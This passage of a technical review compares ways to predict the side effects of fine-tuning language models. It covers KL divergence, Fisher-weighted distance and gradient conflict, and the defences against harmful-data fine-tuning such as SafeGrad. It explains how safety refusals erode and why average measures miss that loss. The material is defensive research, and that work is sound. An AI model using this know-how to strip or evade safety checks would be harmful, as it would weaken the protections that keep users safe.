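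This is good evidence against the idea that the weight change from alignment isolates safety. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude more broadly that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits. Their weight-space experiments don't fully support that conclusion, because all the subspaces are computed from weight changes using Euclidean geometry. None comes from the gradient of a safety loss or from the Fisher matrix on harmful prompts.

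The number of directions removed also matters. Ponkshe and colleagues removed up to 99% of the directions in a matrix, whereas SafeGrad removes a single direction at each step. A defence can work even if safety and usefulness don't occupy separate regions, as long as the task can be learned in the directions that remain, and a large model has many of them.

Still, the finding that the main directions strengthen useful and harmful training alike suggests a problem for Fisher-based methods, because the directions that matter most for refusals may be the ones that matter most for everything. To check, we could compare a Fisher matrix from harmful prompts with one from ordinary tasks by solving F_safety v = μF_task v. If μ were about the same in every direction, no projection could protect refusals without restricting the task in proportion.

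### How well projection works in practice

Yi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to classify the sentiment of sentences, and mixed harmful answers into the customer's data. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to 1,000 harmful prompts that a guard model flagged as unsafe:

| Method | 5% harmful data | 25% harmful data | Average over five mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
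| no defence | 34.9 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| adding refusals to the training data | 3.1 | 37.5 | 22.8 |
| removing the safety prompt only during training | 3.7 | 19.7 | 11.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Accuracy on the customer's task was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with no defence. The results were similar for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. SafeGrad used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as undefended training, mainly because it also has to run the original model.

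It's hard to say how much of this success is due to the projection, because SafeGrad also adds the safety gradient to every update. Under plain gradient descent, projection alone would leave the safety loss unchanged to first order, while the added gradient lowers it and so repairs earlier drift. The experiments don't include a run with the same KL loss and no projection.

Projection alone isn't sufficient to preserve safety. With only ten safety examples and the same projection rule, replacing the KL loss with ordinary training on refusals raised the harmful score from 4.6 to 31.5. The KL loss compares the whole distribution of possible next words, so it gives the projection a much better direction to protect.

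All the mixtures contained at least 5% harmful data, so the results don't show how SafeGrad performs on entirely harmless data. Its conflict test may have little to detect in that case, given a cosine of 0.02. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that two other defences fail badly on harmless data. One depends on a safety probe that never activates on such data. The other, Vaccine, perturbs the model along the gradient of the task loss, and had a 99% attack success rate in one experiment.

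*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* provides a test relevant to harmless fine-tuning. Blocking movement along the paper's reversion direction lowered harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of task performance. The direction evidently contributes to the loss of safety, but blocking it did not eliminate harmfulness, and the paper does not present it as the only direction that matters for safety.

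## Which measure of an update predicts its behavioural side effects?

Every method so far relies on some measure of how much an update disturbs the model. We can compare these measures by fine-tuning many copies of one model, measuring each update in several ways, and checking which measures correlate with lost abilities.

### A task with many correct solutions

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) wanted to explain why reinforcement learning (RL) makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL rewards a model for good answers that it generates itself, while SFT trains it on answers from elsewhere. They needed a task that different models could solve equally well in different ways, so they built one from MNIST digits. The network receives an image of a digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all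 correct.

The network was small, with about half a million weights. It trained first on 500 digits and 500 Fashion-MNIST clothing images, then on the parity task alone. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on the clothing images. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Learning rates ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved during training.

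For each measure, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| forward KL | 0.96 |
| reverse KL | 0.93 |
| total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
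| weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Forward KL is the average divergence KL(original‖fine-tuned), and reverse KL swaps the two models. The first four rows use inputs from the new task. L1 adds up absolute changes, and L2 is ordinary Euclidean length. Shenfeld and colleagues also examined the sparsity and rank of the updates, but neither could serve as a predictor, because the sparsity others had reported for RL disappeared when Shenfeld and colleagues trained at higher numerical precision, and every method produced full-rank weight changes.

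Models with the same accuracy can have very different KL divergences from the original model. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2, and any even digit counts as correct. A network that keeps these probabilities has a KL of zero. A network that answers 0 with probability 0.96, and each of the other even digits with probability 0.01, is also always right but has a forward KL of about 2.1. In the experiment, forgetting plotted against KL followed the same curve for RL and for both ways of labeling.

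Shenfeld and colleagues then tried to reduce forgetting by reducing KL. For each image, they scaled up the original network's probabilities for the correct digits until they added up to 1, which gives the distribution over correct answers closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot less than RL, while SFT on answers from a finished RL model forgot about as much as RL did. The answers a model learns to give therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm used to train it. The experiment doesn't isolate KL as the cause, though, because labels close to the original predictions probably also lead to smaller weight changes.

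The toy task may also overstate how well new-task KL predicts side effects. Digits and clothing share the same ten outputs, and one extra input indicates which kind of image is shown. Training the network to answer 0 or 1 for every digit could easily make it favour clothing classes 0 and 1 too. New-task KL would reflect this shift, but the abilities a language model loses need not be so directly linked to the answers it was learning.

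The fit was looser on language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on math, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six other benchmarks. A quadratic in forward KL fit the forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the scatter to noise in the estimates and point out that the errors average zero, but that is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term. The fits for the other measures come from the toy task, so we don't know how the measures would rank on a language model.

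### Why does the Fisher-weighted distance only tie with the spectral norm?

Half the squared Fisher length of a small update approximates KL, so the Fisher length's 0.58 looks low beside KL's 0.96. Its tie with the spectral norm is even more surprising, because the spectral norm uses no data.

Computing the Fisher on the wrong inputs can make it a poor predictor, as earlier examples showed. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging it over inputs from the old task, where the model's predictions need protecting. They computed forward KL on the new task's inputs, yet it still predicted side effects better.

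Large steps are a more likely reason. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.99, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. An update that lowers the log-odds by 4.6 and one that raises them by 4.6 have the same Fisher length, so the quadratic formula predicts a KL of 0.10 for both. The first actually does damage, cutting the probability to 0.5 with a KL of 0.64. The second does none, since it raises the probability to 0.9999, with a KL of 0.04.

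Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The nearest evidence comes from *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a method that selects fine-tuning data with a low Fisher cost on a reference set. The paper compares that predicted cost with the KL that training actually produced on held-out reference data. These are the results for OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, with the cost expressed as a multiple of SAFE-DRIFT's:

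| Training data | Predicted Fisher cost | Measured KL |
|---|---|---|
| chosen by SAFE-DRIFT | 1 | 0.0084 |
| chosen by LESS | 17 | 0.0087 |
| chosen by Prismatic | 18 | 0.0095 |
| chosen at random | 12 | 0.0097 |
| chosen by DSIR | 52 | 0.0097 |
| all of it | 13 | 0.0122 |

SAFE-DRIFT's predicted side effects were 12 to 52 times smaller than those of the other selections, but its KL was only 3% to 13% lower, which is within the reported spread. Some of this gap is expected, because minimizing an estimate favors cases where the estimate is too low. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of large steps and a crude Fisher matrix.

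The other obvious possible explanation for the 0.58 is a crude approximation of the Fisher matrix. The term "Fisher-weighted L2" suggests one weight per parameter, which would be the diagonal approximation. Ikram and colleagues' comparison of projection spaces didn't include a diagonal version, so it doesn't show how much accuracy that approximation loses. For the toy network, the exact δ'Fδ could be computed without storing the full matrix, because the formula in terms of changes in the scores needs only the rate at which each score changes along δ. If the exact value predicted forgetting much better than 0.58, the diagonal approximation would be the cause. If it didn't, the cause would be large steps.

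The link may also arise because the runs differed greatly in learning rate and length of training. Any measure that grows during training will account for some of the forgetting. Fisher-weighted L2 differs from L1 in both the norm and the weights, and the table has no row for unweighted L2, so we can't tell whether the Fisher weights added anything.

*MixSD* (2026) gives some support to Fisher-weighted displacement. It fine-tunes Qwen 3 models on invented facts and arithmetic rules, and finds that this measure correlates with forgetting far more strongly than raw displacement does. However, raw displacement is an easier baseline to beat than KL divergence is to match. The forgetting was substantial. When the 4-billion-parameter model learned a small set of facts by ordinary fine-tuning, its average on five general benchmarks fell from 82.6 to 43.2.

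Measures of internal activity did no better than the weight measures in the toy task, but results from other models suggest they may still be useful. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It recommends ranking runs by how far their representations drift, or by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among the model's representations of different inputs before and after training. A few hundred unlabeled images are enough. Choosing by weight change instead could select a much worse run. Among runs on one dataset with nearly equal accuracy on the new task, the one with the smallest weight change retained 23.0% on the measure of old abilities, when 86.2% was attainable. Shenfeld and colleagues applied a measure related to CKA to their language models, using random Wikipedia paragraphs as inputs.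 At about the same accuracy, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, which is consistent with SFT's greater forgetting.

The table also omits g_B'δ, the first-order change in the old task's loss, which is the measure that follows most directly from the algebra. An appendix to *RL's Razor* comes close by computing the cosine between each training step and the gradient of the loss on clothing. Steps with a larger KL on the digits tended to point more toward higher clothing loss. But a cosine discards the length of the step, and nobody added up g_B'δ over a whole run to see how well the total predicts forgetting. For small enough steps, that total would equal the change in clothing loss, but computing it requires old data throughout training.

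### Does new-task KL predict forgetting elsewhere?

Other researchers have started to assume the link between KL and forgetting. *GFT* (2026) uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting, and *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes a "KL-forgetting law" in its theory. Two independent checks suggest more caution.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks. They compared RL with two kinds of SFT, one using answers from a larger model and one using the model's own correct answers. The correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52, which gives a straight-line fit an R² of only 0.27, though they estimated KL from just 100 examples.

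The published figures cover 18 runs, and the correlation is weaker when all the runs are pooled than within each task. Within a single task, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both the arithmetic puzzles and the third task. KL ranged from 35 to 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles and from 0.4 to 61 on the other two tasks, presumably because it adds up over all the words of an answer.

KL predicted forgetting mostly because it separated RL from SFT. RL had the lowest KL and forgot the least in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six. KL was therefore good at predicting whether a run would forget a lot or hardly at all, but poor at predicting which of two runs that both forgot would forget more.

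Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked at models that learn from documents. They trained on synthetic news stories or biomedical texts with several methods, and correlated KL on the training text with losses in instruction following and math:

| Model | Training text | Instruction following | Math |
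|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is based on six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to pass the usual 5% test, and none of these eight is clearly different from zero. The biomedical runs also had smaller side effects to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on those texts lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 5.5 points, compared with 14.9 for the news stories, and did not lower Llama's. The table weakens the claim of a general law but does not establish the opposite.

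In the same experiments, the skills that had improved most between the pretrained model and the finished chat model lost most in later fine-tuning. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. The earlier gain is a better guide to which abilities suffer than a single KL value for the whole update, which can't distinguish one skill from another.

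Theory gives a reason for the mixed record. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

B√(H·K/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H the length of an answer in tokens, and K the average KL per token on the *old* task. KL on the new task protects the old one only if the two kinds of input are similar enough. The earlier example of a natural gradient step computed with the new-data Fisher shows what can happen otherwise.

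Even with the right inputs, the bound is loose. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 100 tokens, an average KL of 0.01 per token allows a loss of up to 0.71 in expected reward. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the average KL per token would have to be at most 0.0002.

### Gradient conflict has a poor record

Many methods still rely on the cosine between two tasks' raw gradients, although researchers have doubted this measure for some years. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, counted how often gradients conflicted, meaning their cosine was negative, while one network learned several tasks together. Models with many conflicts early in training tended to perform poorly, but when conflicts were few, their number was only weakly related to performance. Conflicts often became more common late in training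 while the loss kept falling. Making the network larger changed how well joint training worked but barely affected the number of conflicts.

Removing the conflicts didn't help either. PCGrad, which projects out the conflicting gradient component much as SafeGrad does, reached 42.8% average accuracy with a small network on six styles of image, while averaging the losses reached 46.8%. On 40 facial attributes, the two methods performed almost equally well.

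Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-Off?*, ran a more formal audit. Designers of models that both interpret and generate images often try to reduce gradient conflict between these two abilities. Jiang and colleagues broke the idea down into four hypotheses, each with an experiment that could refute it:

- Some measure of conflict has a correlation of at least 0.3 in size with final performance.
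- Training loss is a valid substitute for final performance.
- If conflict fails, measures of what the network computes predict better.
- Conflict becomes predictive when weighted by layer or by stage of training.

Small transformers were trained to draw colored rectangles on a 5 × 5 grid from a description and to answer questions about such grids. Seven ways of combining the gradients, three mixtures of data and three random seeds made 63 configurations. The final score was the average accuracy on the two tasks.

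Conflict a quarter of the way through training had a rank correlation of −0.20 with the final score, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.08. Weighting by layer or stage didn't make it predictive. One block of the network passed the threshold, at −0.36 with an interval that excludes zero, although according to the abstract no cosine for a single layer did. With eight groups of parameters to test, that result could be due to chance. The audit could also have missed a real effect, because the audit's power calculation shows that 63 configurations give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least 0.36 in magnitude.

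When Jiang and colleagues compared conflict and performance at the same point in training, they found correlations of −0.32 for the cosine, 0.34 for the share of conflicting layers and 0.37 for the amount a projection would remove. A lower cosine means more conflict, so more conflict went with better performance on all three measures, though Jiang and colleagues call the signs inconsistent. This pattern is the reverse of the usual premise, and it fits Royer and colleagues' observation about late training.

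Removing the conflict by projection then moved the score by 0.002, compared with a spread of 0.037 between seeds. But there was hardly any conflict to remove, which weakens this evidence. The gradients were nearly orthogonal from the start, and the negative cosines averaged only 0.005 in magnitude. All the measures also used raw gradients, although the training used AdamW. The audit is therefore evidence against cosines as a diagnostic, but it doesn't show whether g_B'δ, computed with the actual steps, would do better.

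Training loss held up well, with a correlation of −0.93 with the score at the end of training and −0.42 a quarter of the way through. Measures of what the network computes also did better than conflict. The next table compares them at all 252 checkpoints, and at the 135 from configurations that mastered drawing. It gives only the size of the strongest conflict measure:

| Measure | All checkpoints | Drawing mastered |
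|---|---|---|
| effective rank | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| probe separability | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| self-consistency | −0.12 | 0.85 |
| ratio of gradient lengths | −0.65 | 0.02 |
| strongest conflict measure | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Effective rank is the number of directions over which the network's internal features spread. Probe separability is how well a simple linear classifier can read the right answer from those features. Self-consistency is the share of questions about its own drawings that the network answers correctly. Once the drawings are nearly perfect, self-consistency is almost the same as accuracy on the question task, which makes up half the score, so its 0.85 is closer to a second measurement of the outcome than to a prediction. The ratio of gradient lengths mainly identified runs that had failed to learn drawing.

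### An average can hide a rare change

All these correlations concern average performance. An average may not show whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, because such requests can be a tiny share of the inputs.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and an update cuts the probability of refusing it from 0.99 to 0.01. The KL on that prompt is 4.5, which adds only 0.00045 to the average. A harmless change of style that adds 0.01 to the KL on every prompt raises the average 22 times as much. And if we estimate the average from 100 random prompts, as Chen and colleagues did, the chance of including even one dangerous prompt is about 1%. We would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance.

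The direction of the KL also matters. Forward KL weights each possible answer by its probability under the original model, so it gives little weight to answers that were almost impossible before the update. If an update raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 100, forward KL is 0.010 and reverse KL is 0.082. Forward KL, the best predictor of average forgetting in the toy task, is therefore about one-eighth as sensitive to this change as reverse KL, the runner-up.

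Safety experiments show the same gap between average and specific damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, harmless fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10% but reduced refusals much more sharply. Alignment had also made the Fisher matrix on safety data much smaller. This fits the two-class example, where a nearly certain answer has a small Fisher value even though a large shift can still overturn it. A low Fisher-weighted distance on safety prompts may therefore reflect the model's confidence before fine-tuning more than the safety of the update.

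Average drift in a model's internal representations can also mislead. *Safety Anchor* (2026) finds that the size of this drift is decoupled from safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) argues that the size of a weight change is not enough, and attributes the loss of safety during fine-tuning on harmless data to gradual drift in particular directions. These papers use different models and measures, so they don't provide a ranking of measures like the one for forgetting.

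Measuring KL on the relevant prompts is an obvious improvement. *DataShield* (2026) scores harmless training examples by how much they threaten safety, then measures token-by-token KL between the fine-tuned models and the original on harmful prompts. KL was minimal for models trained on examples with low risk scores. However, using safety data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The overlap score δ'Fδ uses such data, but it separated types of training data better than it predicted harm. KL on harmful prompts is also an average. If one type of request makes up 1% of the test prompts, the model's refusal rate on it could fall from 99% to 1%, and the average would rise by only 0.045.
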